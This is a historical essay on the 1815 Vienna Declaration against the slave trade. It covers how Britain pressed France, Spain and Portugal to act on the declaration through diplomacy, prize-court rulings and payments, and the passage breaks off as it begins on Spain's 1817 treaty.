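# The 1815 Vienna Declaration Against the Slave Trade and How Reluctant States Were Brought to Comply

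## The slave trade and Britain's position at the end of the Napoleonic Wars

The Atlantic slave trade was the purchase of captives in Africa and their shipment for sale, mostly to plantations in the Americas. On 8 February 1815, eight European powers signed a declaration at the Congress of Vienna, which met to settle Europe's affairs after the Napoleonic Wars. The declaration condemned the trade as repugnant to humanity and universal morality but set no date for ending it. Three of the signatories, France, Spain and Portugal, had colonists who wanted more captives, and their governments intended to let the trade continue for years. Britain, whose ministers had pressed for the declaration, spent the next half century getting reluctant states to act on it by paying some of them, searching their ships and trying the ships in court, and eventually using force.

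Parliament had banned British subjects from the slave trade in 1807, and in 1815 the Royal Navy was stronger than any other fleet. But with the war over, the navy had no lawful way to stop other countries' slave ships.

### Who carried captives and who bought them

Until 1807 Britain was the largest carrier in the slave trade. British ships took 52 percent of the captives transported between 1791 and 1805, according to Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. Most captives were transported to produce sugar, and the crop from the British West Indies alone was worth about 4 percent of Great Britain's national income. The trade was still near its peak in the 1790s, when the colonies of the West Indies and Brazil, together with the United States, took in 771,000 captives,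 just short of the record set in the 1780s.

After Britain withdrew from the trade, the main buyers were Spanish planters in Cuba, Portuguese planters in Brazil and French planters in the Caribbean islands that France still claimed. Spain and Portugal allowed unrestricted slave trading under their flags. When British diplomats raised the subject in 1807, the Portuguese foreign minister answered that it was "utterly impracticable" for his country even to discourage the trade, as Martinez recounts in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (2008).

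France's revolutionary government abolished slavery in the colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it within a decade. A revolt of enslaved people cost France its richest sugar colony, which became Haiti, and the war with Britain kept most French slave ships in port. In 1814, French merchants therefore hoped mainly to revive the slave trade.

Two states had already legislated against the trade, Denmark in 1792 and the United States in March 1807. The American ban took effect the following year and within a decade had largely stopped captives from entering American territory. But Congress spent very little on policing American ships on the high seas, which mattered a great deal later.

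### What the 1807 Act banned

Parliament's Act for the Abolition of the Slave Trade came into force on 1 May 1807. The Act, reprinted in *Legislation on the slave trade*, made it unlawful for British subjects, and for anyone living in Britain or its colonies, to buy, sell or ship captives from Africa, to fit out a vessel for the purpose, or to insure such a voyage. An offender forfeited the ship to the Crown and owed £100 for each captive, half to the Crown and half to whoever had informed and sued. A vessel that had cleared a British port by 1 May could still finish its voyage if it landed its captives in the West Indies by 1 March 1808.

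The Act did not abolish slavery itself. Planters in colonies such as Jamaica could keep the people they already held, and Parliament did not legislate to free them until 1833. Abolitionists had deliberately chosen to attack the trade first. They judged an immediate attack on slavery hopeless because the colonial economies depended on it, whereas accounts of the Atlantic crossing by sailors and freed slaves had already led the public to see the trade as the cruellest part of the system. They also expected that planters who could no longer buy replacements would have to treat the people they held better.

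Captives whom the navy took off illegal ships gained only limited freedom. The Crown took title to them only to extinguish anyone else's claim, and nobody could sell them again. But officials could enlist them in the army or navy, or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years, with or without their agreement. Captors earned a bounty for each person delivered in good health. It was up to £40 for a man, £30 for a woman and £10 for a child when the ship was a prize of war, and half that when a naval officer had seized it for breaking the Act. Naval crews on the African coast therefore had a financial incentive to catch slavers.

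### Why one state's ban moved the trade

The Act applied only to British subjects and residents. After it took effect in May 1807, planters in Cuba and Brazil wanted as many captives as before, and dealers on the African coast had as many to sell. Parliament had removed the largest group of carriers, but merchants of other countries could take over their business, and a British or American investor could stay in the trade by putting his ship under another flag. A ship's flag was its claimed nationality, which determined whose law applied on board and whose warships could stop it. The movement of a banned activity to a flag, route or country that the ban does not reach is called displacement. Some British politicians had foreseen it. Henry Dundas, arguing in 1792 for a gradual ban, told the House of Commons that an immediate one would hand the trade to foreign merchants.

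The best contemporary witness to the switching of flags is Robert Thorpe, chief judge of the court that Britain set up in its West African colony of Sierra Leone to rule on captured slave ships. "[T]he Americans swarm on the Coast," he wrote to London in 1812, in a letter quoted in Helfman's *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone* (2006), and he described them trading under Spanish or Portuguese flags, papers and even citizenship. Thorpe had a motive to press the point, since he was asking for wider powers to condemn ships, but American judges without that motive were saying much the same a decade later. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Antelope* (1825), Chief Justice John Marshall treated the use of foreign flags by American slavers as so notorious that a court needed no evidence of it. The practice is well established, but its scale is much harder to estimate because a well-disguised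 American ship would also look Spanish in the records.

The ban also put British colonies at a disadvantage on the price of sugar, because rival colonies went on receiving enslaved labourers and so could open new land and cut their costs. Kaufmann and Pape calculate that in the thirty-five years after the ban, sugar output fell by nearly 25 percent in the British West Indies and rose by more than 210 percent in the competing slave economies. Britain's share of world production fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent by 1850. The ban cannot account for all of this, since Parliament's 1833 emancipation law affected the same plantations during this period. But the trend was plain to the planters early on.

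British West Indian planters had been the strongest opponents of the 1807 Act, but once it passed they quickly became, in Martinez's account, supporters of every effort to stop the foreign slave trade. They could not get their own supply of slaves back, so they wanted to cut off everyone else's. This gave the government a useful ally at home, but it also let foreign governments explain Britain's zeal as an attempt to cripple their sugar colonies after crippling its own.

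### Seizing foreign slavers in wartime

The law of nations, as contemporaries called international law, let a state at war stop neutral merchant ships at sea to find out whether they belonged to the enemy, carried contraband or were running a blockade. If a naval captain found cause, he took the ship to a prize court. If the court condemned the ship, ruling that the seizure was lawful and that the owners had forfeited it, the government and the crew could divide the proceeds. While the war lasted, British officers could use this power against slave ships, and they began bringing them before vice-admiralty courts, the colonial branches of Britain's maritime court system.

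The leading case was the *Amedie*, an American brig. According to SlaveVoyages, a database of slaving voyages, it left Charleston on 1 August 1807, loaded 108 captives at Bonny in the Bight of Biafra, and reached the British island of Tortola on 27 December with 103 of them alive. Martinez, working from the law report, dates the capture to 1808 and says the ship was carrying 105 captives to Cuba. The vice-admiralty court at Tortola condemned the ship, and the owner appealed to London.

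Sir William Grant gave the appeal court's judgment in 1810. He conceded that Britain had no right to legislate for other countries, and that neither treaty nor custom had made the slave trade illegal everywhere. But Parliament had declared the trade contrary to justice and humanity, and he thought that was enough for a British court to presume it unlawful. The judge in *Somerset v. Stewart* (1772) had reasoned similarly about slavery, holding that something so odious could exist only where a specific law supported it. Grant's presumption put the burden of proof on the owner, who could recover his ship and captives only by showing that his own country's law entitled him to trade in them. American law gave the *Amedie*'s owner no such right (Congress had forbidden the fitting-out of slave ships in American ports as early as 1794), so he had no claim that the court could uphold.

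The *Amedie* rule let Britain enforce other countries' bans on the slave trade, but where a country had no ban, the owner could meet the burden of proof by producing his own country's law. That happened with the *Diana*, a Swedish ship that the Sierra Leone court had condemned on the ground that no civilised nation any longer authorised the trade. Sir William Scott, the judge of the High Court of Admiralty in London, called that assertion "by no means sustainable" and returned the ship and its captives to the owner because Swedish law still allowed the trade. Followed strictly, the rule caught Americans and Danes but not the subjects of Spain and Portugal, who were supplying the two largest remaining markets. Grant had hinted that no court should ever return human beings to a slave trader, whatever his country's law, but Scott did so in the *Diana*.

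Thorpe, at Sierra Leone, did not follow it strictly. He reasoned in 1812 that the 1807 Act was an authoritative statement of the law of nations, so he could condemn any slave ship that a treaty with Britain did not expressly protect. Only Portugal had such a treaty, signed in 1810, and it covered only trade from Portugal's own African possessions, whose boundaries were unsettled. Thorpe therefore condemned Spanish, Dutch and many Portuguese vessels. When he asked London for guidance, Scott replied that he must obey Acts of Parliament and respect treaties, and decide the remaining cases himself. Portugal protested formally in 1813. The United States had gone to war with Britain in 1812, partly over British searches of American merchant ships, though slave ships were not the cause.

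### What peace took away

Britain's legal power to seize foreign slave ships depended on its being at war. In the American slave-ship case *La Jeune Eugenie* (1822), reported in *Federal Cases*, a lawyer for the French owners argued that the *Amedie* judgment could stand only because the ship was already lawfully before the court as a wartime prize. Without the war, British officers would have had no right to board the ship. In peacetime a warship could stop a foreign merchant ship on the high seas only on suspicion of piracy, and slave trading was not piracy under the general law of nations. The British government admitted this in July 1816, and Scott confirmed it the next year in the case of a French slaver, *Le Louis*.

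Marshall later stated the principle behind this bluntly in the *Antelope* opinion: "Russia and Geneva have equal rights." Each state makes law only for itself, so the trade stayed lawful for the subjects of any government that had not forbidden it, no matter how many others had.

Britain's navy could have gone on stopping foreign slave ships in peacetime, since no other fleet could prevent it. But ministers feared that their own courts would order the ships returned, and that other maritime states would take the searches as proof of the common suspicion that Britain was using the slave trade as a pretext for controlling everyone's shipping. To search foreign slavers, Britain therefore needed the consent of the states whose flags they flew. Peace also reopened the sea to French merchants, and Britain's May 1814 treaty with France allowed them five more years of slaving.

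The Congress of Vienna, which opened in the autumn of 1814 and ended the following June, was the obvious place to ask for that consent. Diplomats from nearly every European state came to redraw borders and agree on a lasting settlement. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, the four powers that had done most to defeat Napoleon, expected to decide the large questions among themselves, but France, now under a restored king, soon joined them. Spain, Portugal and Sweden, which had also signed the peace of 1814, were the other three of the eight powers.

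Viscount Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, spoke for Britain. He had opposed the 1807 Act, and in private he thought it wrong to force abolition on other nations: "Morals were never well taught by the sword." He took the subject to Vienna because a huge petition campaign in the summer of 1814 had left the government little choice. He had to promote a norm, a shared standard of what states ought to do whether or not any law enforces it, and so far Britain was the only great sea power prepared to act on it. Russia, Austria and Prussia supported him readily, but they had no significant maritime empires, so they gave up nothing by agreeing and their agreement would stop almost no ships. France, Spain and Portugal, which had the ships and the colonies, refused.

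Each state's refusal to ban the trade did more harm because slave traders from other countries could sail under its flag. In 1822 Joseph Story, the judge in *La Jeune Eugenie*, wrote that France and Portugal were by then the only European states whose flags still covered the trade, and that an American who wanted a French owner on paper could buy one cheaply. The schooner in the case had been built in America and owned there until about two years before its capture.

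## How the declaration was negotiated and what it bound its signers to

### The French peace and the petitions against it

When Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, brought the peace treaty with France into the House of Commons on 6 June 1814, members cheered loudly. William Wilberforce, who had been moving motions against the slave trade for twenty-six years, told them he could not join in, because he saw in Castlereagh's hand a death warrant for a multitude of innocent people. He objected to an additional article between Britain and France. In it, the two governments promised to press all the powers of Christendom at the coming Congress to declare the trade abolished, and France promised to end its own trade in any case by 1 June 1819. Until then, French merchants could buy captives without limit. Britain was also returning France's trading forts in Africa and most of the French colonies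 it had captured, where British law had kept out new captives for seven years.

Wilberforce thought the delay would make abolition harder. According to Hansard's report of 6 June 1814, he argued that France had no ship, merchant or capital in the trade in 1814 and still would not give it up, so it was unlikely to do so in 1819, when it would have all three. He also expected traders who knew the deadline to carry off as many people as possible before it. He asked for at least a limit on tonnage, or on the number of captives each colony could receive. Another member, Lord Milton, asked whether Britain would go to war if France broke its promise, but no minister answered him that day.

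Abolitionists outside Parliament organised within two weeks. On 17 June a meeting at the Freemasons' Hall in London, chaired by the Duke of Gloucester, the king's nephew, unanimously passed resolutions regretting that the treaty had not ended the trade at once. The resolutions are printed in NCSE's *Abolition of the Slave Trade*. Four days later the veteran campaigner Clarkson suggested in *Abolition of the slave trade*, a one-page printed letter, that readers send petitions to Parliament. London's petition reached the Commons on 27 June with 38,000 signatures, along with twenty-four others from around the country. Members presented thirty-seven more the next day, including the Quakers' petition printed in Hansard. By the end of July the Commons had received 772. Estimates of the total number of signatures run from just over 750,000 to nearly a million, in a country of about 12 million people.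 If nobody signed twice, between one person in sixteen and one in twelve signed, counting children.

Castlereagh defended the article in the Commons on 27 June, as Hansard's *Commons Chamber* reports. He told the House that he had asked the French first for immediate abolition, then for abolition in three years instead of five, and then for a promise to stay away from the part of the African coast where British efforts had already stopped the trade. The French ministers refused all three requests, saying that they would abolish the trade themselves but would not let another power dictate when, and that their people would find it disgraceful to recover the colonies on such terms. His remark about morals and the sword comes from the end of this speech. Much of his earlier argument was practical. He argued that Austria, Prussia and Russia would not have prolonged the war over the slave trade,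 and that even educated French people believed Britain wanted abolition in order to hold back their colonies.

An opposition speaker replied that refusing to hand over colonies at the end of a war was different from starting one. The allies held Paris, and Britain held the islands. Castlereagh answered that France would have refused to take the colonies back on condition that it abolish the slave trade. He may have been right about French pride, but without the colonies France would have had few places of its own to sell captives, so a refusal would have served Wilberforce's purpose nearly as well as a promise. Castlereagh's better argument was that keeping the islands would have looked like greed when he was about to negotiate the settlement of Europe with allied governments that already suspected Britain of it.

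The Commons then agreed to an address to the Prince Regent, and Castlereagh accepted it. It asked the government to get the French term shortened if possible, and to keep French traders away from the cleared coast in any case. It also asked ministers to seek a general and solemn engagement at the Congress to abolish the trade at a fixed date within five years. Within weeks Castlereagh wrote to Britain's ambassador in Madrid that the nation was "bent upon this object" and that ministers had to build their policy on it.

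### What Britain offered before the Congress

Governments with little at stake agreed quickly. On 31 May 1814, the day after signing the peace, Castlereagh asked Austria, Prussia and Russia to help abolish the trade, and all three said yes. *The Slave Trade Question in European Diplomacy, 1807-1822* (Hurst, 1966), a thesis based largely on the printed state papers, suggests they hoped for British support on other matters in return. The Dutch government banned the trade on 15 June, hoping to recover colonies that Britain had captured. Sweden had promised a ban in 1813 in exchange for the island of Guadeloupe.

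Spain was much harder to persuade. Sir Henry Wellesley, the ambassador in Madrid, began pressing the foreign minister, the Duke of San Carlos, in June. In a treaty that July, Spain condemned the trade as unjust and inhumane and promised not to let foreigners use its flag for the trade. Castlereagh then offered money for a ban within five years and warned that Britain might boycott Spanish colonial produce if Spain refused. In October San Carlos promised instead to confine Spanish traders in West Africa to the coast between the equator and 10° north, and to end the trade after eight years. Castlereagh refused to pay for a ban that was eight years away.

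France had the influence to persuade other states, and British ministers hoped that Spain and Portugal would follow if it gave way. Talleyrand, the French foreign minister, wrote in his own instructions for the Congress, drafted in August 1814, that the French trade was a matter for France alone. Before the Congress met, Britain asked France to stop buying captives on the north-western coast, to accept a mutual right for warships to search and seize slave ships, and to join a commercial boycott of any state that broke an agreed code on the trade. Talleyrand assured Britain only that the king would restrain his subjects north of the equator. Meanwhile, Hurst reports, British merchants were fitting out slave ships at Nantes and Bordeaux.

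The idea of paying France to abolish the trade seems to have come from Talleyrand. Clarkson heard that France would abolish it immediately in return for a good colony and pressed ministers to offer one. Castlereagh suspected a manoeuvre to draw an offer out of Britain. When the Duke of Wellington, then ambassador in Paris, asked about it, Talleyrand admitted that he might have casually mentioned something of the kind to an abolitionist peer. The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, was annoyed but went ahead because he feared that refusing would alienate too many people at home. In *O Congresso de Viena, o tráfico de escravos*, Alamino (2017) draws on the historian Jerome Reich to put the offer at £3 million or the island of Trinidad. Castlereagh made the proposal to Talleyrand in Vienna on 8 October. Talleyrand did not respond, and nothing came of it.

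Castlereagh blamed the campaign at home, complaining to Liverpool on 25 October that abolition would have been closer if the government could have used ordinary persuasion, "instead of being placed in the predicament of being expected to purchase concessions". His experience in May weakens this claim, because he had relied on persuasion in Paris before there were any petitions and could not get the term below five years. But he was right that the petitions weakened his bargaining position in one respect, since every foreign minister could now see how badly the British cabinet needed a result. Talleyrand certainly saw it, and wrote to Louis XVIII that Castlereagh seemed overawed by Parliament.

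### Who sat, and what Britain asked for

The negotiators spent most of the autumn on territorial disputes. According to Hurst, the states that favoured immediate abolition (Britain, Russia, Prussia, Austria, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands) stated in a late November memorandum that they would act together to reduce France's deadline for abolition to three years and would press Spain and Portugal as well. France made a small concession in December, forbidding its subjects to buy captives on the West African coast north of Cape Palmas, in what is now southern Liberia. On 14 December it also proposed that the eight powers set up a commission on the slave trade. Talleyrand's government could then say that it had done what the May article required.

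The Portuguese representative, Count Palmela, immediately objected that only powers with sugar colonies should sit on such a commission. Pedro Gómez Labrador, for Spain, agreed. The argument became so heated that the eight dropped the idea and adjourned.

Castlereagh needed nearly everyone's goodwill that winter for reasons besides the slave trade. Russia wanted most of Poland and Prussia wanted Saxony, and for some weeks war among the allies looked possible. On 2 January 1815 he had a cordial talk with Tsar Alexander about the slave trade. The next day Britain signed a secret treaty with Austria and France, described in King's Collections' *The Congress of Vienna*, that grew out of alarm at Russian and Prussian ambitions. Castlereagh could hardly threaten Talleyrand or the Tsar over the slave trade that month, because he needed French help to resist Russia's territorial claims and Russian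 help to press France on the trade.

Castlereagh reopened the question on 16 January, and the eight powers formed a special conference on the slave trade. Labrador and Palmela again tried to confine it to the colonial powers, which would have left Britain alone against France, Spain and Portugal. Castlereagh answered that the subject by its nature concerned humanity, so no power could be excluded. He prevailed, and all eight took part in the further meetings on 20 and 28 January and 4 and 8 February. With Austria, Prussia, Russia and Sweden included, five of the eight favoured prompt abolition. A majority could not bind a sovereign state, however, so the additional powers could only add pressure.

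Palmela and Labrador still had a fair point about which powers should have seats, because Austria, Prussia and Russia were voting on a sacrifice that others would make. Milton had made a similar point in the Commons the previous June, saying he found little consolation in the support of monarchs whose subjects could not carry on the trade anyway.

Two of Britain's four aims at the conference were old demands, immediate abolition and, failing that, a fixed date for ending the trade. France, Spain and Portugal refused both. Castlereagh also wanted a standing committee to keep the powers working on the question after the Congress ended. The declaration did not create one, but ten months later Britain and France agreed to a weaker version, under which they would work out further measures through their ministers in London and Paris.

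The boycott was the boldest of the four proposals, and Castlereagh had already put it to the continental powers in October. States that had abolished the trade would stop buying colonial produce, chiefly sugar, from states that had not. Austria, Prussia and Russia had few ships on the African coast, but they bought sugar and so could have taken part, and nobody would have had to board a foreign vessel. However, British colonies also sold sugar, so a European embargo on Cuban and Brazilian crops would have enriched the planters whom foreigners suspected of being behind the campaign. The powers never adopted the boycott. Portugal, meanwhile, had settled separately with Britain on 22 January, accepting money in return for a ban that applied only north of the equator.

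### The Spanish and Portuguese case

Spain had called the slave trade inhumane in its July treaty, and Portugal had accepted the principle of gradual abolition in 1810. Neither defended the trade as good, but they argued about the supply of enslaved labor, about who had the right to choose the date of abolition, and about Britain's sincerity.

San Carlos had made the argument about supply to Wellesley in June 1814. He said that when Britain abolished its trade, its colonies held twenty black people for every white one, whereas in Spain's colonies the enslaved population was only now equal to the European. He argued that Britain had stopped buying once it had enough, and that Spain was entitled to do the same. The comparison does show that British planters had bought on a far larger scale, but it is a poor measure of shortage, because the ratio depends as much on how many Europeans had settled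 in a colony as on how many captives its planters had bought. Planters in Cuba and Brazil wanted more workers than they had, but the Spanish and Portuguese colonies were not cut off from the trade in 1814. The *Monthly Magazine*, an English periodical that Hurst quotes with some caution, estimated that ships were still carrying about 80,000 captives a year across the Atlantic, compared with 100,000 in 1807, and that most of the ships flew Spanish or Portuguese flags.

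Wellesley's reply was no more reliable. He told San Carlos that the trade was not really a Spanish business because most of the slavers were Americans or Britons. He had good evidence for the slavers' nationalities, since British officials in West Africa had been reporting the same for years. He also claimed that few captives reached Spanish plantations because most went on to the United States. That is hard to reconcile with the American ban of 1808, or with the rise of Cuba as one of the two largest remaining markets.

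The Spanish and Portuguese ministers argued that each government was sovereign, knew its own colonies, and had to choose its own date for ending the trade. This was legally sound, and Castlereagh did not dispute it. He had told the Commons that it took a long time to persuade even Britain and that other countries deserved the same patience. Much of Spain's American empire was in revolt, and its ministers also feared that a sudden ban might drive the loyal colonies to join. Palmela, according to Alamino, rejected five years as too short for so large an economic change, and the talks moved on to eight.

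Spain and Portugal asked for time to end the trade but did not say how they would use it. They could have capped the number of voyages each year, as Wilberforce had suggested for France, or stopped licensing new ships, but they offered no such measures. They offered only to limit where their traders could buy slaves, and a trader shut out of one stretch of coast could go to another.

Accounts of the Congress sometimes get the deadlines for abolition wrong. The Congress did not set the deadlines of five years for France and eight for Spain that History Weblog's *Britain pushes the Congress of Vienna to end slave trade* (2018) attributes to it. France's five years came from the May 1814 article. Spain's eight came from an offer San Carlos made in October 1814, which Britain would not pay for and the other powers never wrote down. For Portugal's January treaty, Alamino, who cites the printed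 text, finds that the two governments left the date of total abolition to a later agreement, whereas Hurst gives the date as January 1823.

The suspicion about British motives was the most damaging of the arguments, and it had a factual basis. According to the account repeated by History Weblog, the other ambassadors could not see why Castlereagh cared so much, and they concluded that Britain's own West Indian islands were well stocked with slaves while the islands it was giving back were empty. The claim about the returned islands was close to the truth for the French ones, because Britain had kept new captives out of them. The claim about Britain's own islands was also close to the truth, because Parliament had argued about abolition for nearly two decades before voting for it, which gave planters ample time to buy. Wilberforce told the Commons that the great evil had begun with Britain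 and that its long delays were to blame.

But this theory does not explain why Britain wanted abolition. The West Indian planters had fought the 1807 Act, and the pressure on Castlereagh in 1814 came from hundreds of thousands of petitioners, most of whom owned no plantations. A foreign diplomat in Vienna could not easily tell which group's motives lay behind British policy, however, because the planters were by then demanding the same thing as the petitioners. Castlereagh also could not prove his good faith by pointing to what Britain had given up, because in 1815 the ban's heaviest costs to Britain were still to come.

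### The text, clause by clause

Culture.fr's *Déclaration des huit Cours* (2014) reproduces the French original, which is little more than a page long and more than half preamble. Representatives of all eight powers signed it, including Talleyrand, Labrador, Palmela and Austria's Metternich.

The preamble opens with the famous moral condemnation, in slightly evasive wording. The signers attribute the judgement to others, observing that "just and enlightened men of all times" have regarded the slave trade as repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality. They speak for themselves only later, when they call it a trade that has long desolated Africa, degraded Europe and afflicted humanity.

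The signers then offered an excuse, saying that the special circumstances in which the trade arose and the difficulty of stopping it abruptly had to some extent concealed how odious it was to continue it. This was close to the Spanish and Portuguese position, and those governments could later cite it as an admission that ending the trade suddenly was a real problem. But in the same sentence, the signers added that "the public voice" had now risen in all civilised countries to demand an end to the trade as soon as possible.

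The declaration's claim that the public voice in all civilised countries called for abolition was untrue. Castlereagh had told the Commons only seven months earlier that people in the French interior did not even know that Britain had abolished the trade. The French upper house openly opposed abolition, and he had warned members not to expect much public feeling against the trade in Spain or Portugal. The public calls for abolition came mostly from British petitioners. But a government that signed the declaration and went on defending the trade was, by its own signature, excluding itself from the civilised countries, and in 1815 the ministers of a restored monarchy cared a good deal about being counted among them.

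The next clause carries more legal weight than the condemnation but gets less attention. The signers record that all the powers with colonies had recognised, in laws, treaties or other formal engagements, "the obligation and the necessity" of abolishing the trade. France had done so in the May article, Spain in its July treaty and Portugal in its treaty of 1810. Each had made its promise to Britain, and Portugal's was hedged. In the declaration, the three governments acknowledged these promises together before the five other signers and called abolition an obligation.

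The preamble then recalls the Anglo-French promise to seek universal and definitive abolition, and proclaims in the sovereigns' names a *vœu*, or wish, to put an end to the trade. In the operative sentence, the signers declare that they regard universal abolition as a measure particularly worthy of their attention, and that they sincerely desire to help carry it out as promptly and effectively as possible, "by all the means at their disposal". They do not name any means, so the phrase could cover a boycott or a right of search, but also a mere diplomatic letter.

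In a separate paragraph, the signers write that they know their sovereigns too well to suppose that these rulers would pursue this aim without due regard for the interests, habits and even prejudices of their subjects. The declaration therefore cannot prejudge the date that each power might consider most suitable for ending the trade, a reservation that Labrador and Palmela had sought.

A state could choose a late date for ending its slave trade, but the declaration made the date at which the trade must end everywhere a subject of negotiation among the powers. The signers also promised to use every means to secure and hasten abolition, and not to regard their "reciprocal engagement" as fulfilled until their joint efforts had completely succeeded.

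Some absences matter too. The text does not define the slave trade, mention slavery, provide for searching ships, or attach a penalty to anything.

### Whether it bound anyone

Martinez reads the declaration as non-binding and close to cheap talk, a game theory term for statements that require no sacrifice or commitment from the speaker. Michel Erpelding, a legal historian, thinks it bound the signers to a long-term goal. Which reading is right depends largely on what one expects a binding promise to do.

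The declaration's vocabulary of wish, desire and zeal supports Martinez's reading, as does the fact that no government had to change any law on 9 February 1815. A state could comply by naming a date in the distant future, or by naming none and agreeing to talk. The declaration also gave British officers no new authority at sea, and this had not changed when Scott decided *Le Louis* two years later. Oxford University Press' *Vienna and the abolition of the slave trade* reaches a similar conclusion, describing the declaration as more the expression of a lofty cause than a source of concrete duties, except for the commitment to start negotiating.

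That exception is where Erpelding's reading gets its grip. A duty to negotiate towards a stated end is still a duty. Alamino, who describes the text as a declaration of principles and empty in the sense that it sets no deadline, also concludes that the states had obliged themselves to negotiate later on. The engagement clause points the same way, because a government that had promised nothing would have no need to specify when its promise ran out. In June 1815 the powers also annexed the declaration to the Congress's Final Act, whose Article 118 gave the annexes the same force as if the drafters had written them into the main treaty. (Spain held out against the Final Act until 1817, but it had signed the declaration itself.)

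The conduct of the reluctant states is perhaps the best evidence against the view that the declaration was empty words. If it had carried no consequences, Labrador and Palmela could have signed it quickly. Instead they fought over who could attend the talks and held out for a paragraph protecting their own dates for abolition. People do not usually negotiate an escape clause from a document that they think will not constrain them. They may have feared embarrassment rather than legal liability, but embarrassment in front of seven other courts was also a consequence.

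The declaration bound its signers to very little. After February 1815 a signatory broke its word if it refused to discuss a date for ending the trade, or if it announced that it meant to keep the trade for good. It could still send out any number of slave ships in the meantime. No court could hear a complaint, and the only remedy was for the other seven signatories to object. Britain made most of those objections, starting at the later conferences of Aix-la-Chapelle and Verona. Over the decades of campaigning that followed, the declaration was useful mainly because British diplomats no longer had to persuade Spain and Portugal that the trade should end and could instead press them for a date.

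### Two French bans in one year

Castlereagh still hoped to buy France's agreement to abolition. In mid-February 1815, shortly before he left Vienna, he offered to pay Joachim Murat, the Napoleonic king of Naples, to abdicate if France would abolish the slave trade at once. Talleyrand wanted the Bourbon family back on the throne of Naples and urged Louis XVIII to consider the offer. He thought France could use what he called the English "mania" for abolition.

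The discussion ended when Napoleon landed in southern France on 1 March. He entered Paris on 20 March, the same day that Castlereagh reported to the Commons on what he had achieved in Vienna, and abolished the French slave trade by decree on 29 March. The ban took effect immediately. It prohibited slaving voyages from French ports and the landing of captives for sale in French colonies, and offenders could lose their ship and cargo. Owners whose ships had already sailed could still sell the people on board.

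Nobody supposed that Napoleon had been converted to abolitionism, since he had restored slavery in the colonies thirteen years earlier. He wanted Britain to tolerate his return, and he knew that British voters had been petitioning for an end to the French slave trade, which he could decree himself. A London cartoonist drew him as a Methodist preacher. Many abolitionists were still delighted, and some remarked that he had at least ended the idle discussion at Vienna, which embarrassed their own government.

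After Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo in June 1815, it was unclear whether the restored king, Louis XVIII, would keep Napoleon's ban on the slave trade. Hansard reports that on 5 June Castlereagh had told the Commons that the state of affairs was "most favourable" to getting what Parliament wanted from Louis. IALS's *Protocol on the abolition of the slave trade by France* lists a conference of the four powers on the subject on 26 July. The next day Castlereagh argued that Napoleon's decree still bound France, since Louis had promised during his exile in Ghent to end the trade. Talleyrand replied on 30 July that all of Napoleon's decrees were void, but conceded that the king had abolished the trade himself.

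Hurst writes that the second peace treaty, of November 1815, merely repeated the five-year term of the first, which he finds strange after what Talleyrand had said. But in the additional article printed in The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, Britain and France state that each has already prohibited its subjects "without restriction" from taking any part in the trade. The printed treaty text is better evidence than Hurst's account, so France had given up its five years, at least on paper.

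French merchants, planters and colonies had changed little between May 1814, when French ministers insisted that they needed five more years of the slave trade, and November 1815. But in the meantime two successive French governments had needed Britain, one to stay in power and the other to regain it. The five-year term had therefore reflected France's pride and bargaining strength more than the time its economy needed to adjust. French traders had barely restarted, so France lost little by conceding, as Wilberforce had said would be the case if it conceded early.

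Louis XVIII's government had given up little by promising to end the trade, and it was slow to act on the promise. It issued no order to confiscate slave ships until January 1817 and passed no law against the trade until April 1818, a little over a year before the original deadline. Enforcement was weak for years after that. Spain and Portugal, whose merchants were heavily involved in the trade, had not been invaded in 1815, and their kings did not depend on a British army that year to keep their thrones. Neither country brought its date forward, and Britain went back to offering them money.

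## Paying reluctant states to accept partial bans

### Portugal and the equator

Britain first extracted a promise from Portugal during the war, when the Portuguese court had fled to Brazil to escape a French invasion and relied on British military support and credit, including a loan of £600,000 raised in London in 1809. In return, Martinez writes, the court grudgingly signed the treaty of February 1810, which committed Portugal to gradual abolition without a date and limited its traders to Portuguese territory in Africa. British officers then used the treaty as grounds for seizing Portuguese slave ships. By 1814 the owners had many claims against Britain, and Castlereagh made settling them part of a bargain at Vienna.

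Britain and Portugal signed two agreements on consecutive days in January 1815. In the first, The Gazette's *Convention between Great Britain and Portugal*, Britain promised £300,000 to settle claims for ships detained before June 1814. Portugal's prince regent would decide who received it, with Britain "renouncing any interference whatever in the disposal of this money". In the second, Portugal banned its subjects from buying captives on the African coast north of the equator, and Britain cancelled the unpaid balance of the 1809 loan.

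The equator line replaced the five-year and eight-year deadlines that Count Palmela had discussed at Vienna. Alamino calls this a triumph of Portuguese diplomacy, and the text of the treaty, reproduced in *Treaty concerning the slave trade*, supports him. The two governments left the date for ending the rest of the trade to a later treaty. Britain also promised to issue orders preventing any interruption to Portuguese slavers trading with Portuguese territory south of the line. The British navy had been seizing such ships for years.

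Most of Portugal's slave trade supplied Brazil. The ban was weak because it covered only captives bought on the African coast north of the equator, so a merchant from Rio de Janeiro could still legally buy people in Angola and carry them home. Martinez instead attributes the weakness to Brazil's own location south of the equator. The treaty did close one route, since Portuguese ships could now supply only Portugal's own possessions across the Atlantic and could no longer lawfully sell captives in Cuba.

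Britain was slow to pay, and in a convention of July 1817 it had to promise the £300,000 again, in two halves with 5 percent interest. Portugal now let British warships search its merchant ships for illegally bought captives. The two governments also listed the places where the trade remained lawful, which were Mozambique, Angola between 8° and 18° south, and a stretch around Cabinda that Portugal claimed. The list omitted the coast from the equator to about 5° south, so the exemption was somewhat narrower than in 1815, but it still had no end date.

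British ministers were vague at home about when Portugal would end its slave trade. When Wilberforce complained in July 1819 that Portugal alone had fixed no date, Castlereagh answered, according to Hansard, that it had stipulated for eight years, which had not yet run out. Neither agreement contains an eight-year limit. He was probably thinking of the eight years discussed at Vienna. Counted from January 1815, they would end in January 1823, the deadline some historians report.

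### Spain refuses a large offer and accepts a smaller one

Wilberforce had expected Spain to give in easily. In a letter of April 1814, quoted in *The treaty of 1817* (1981), he called it providential that only Spain and Portugal still had an interest in the trade, since "they may surely be compelled into assent". Spain needed British money and goodwill, but Cuba's planters had been telling Madrid since 1811 that abolition would ruin the island and might cost Spain the colony.

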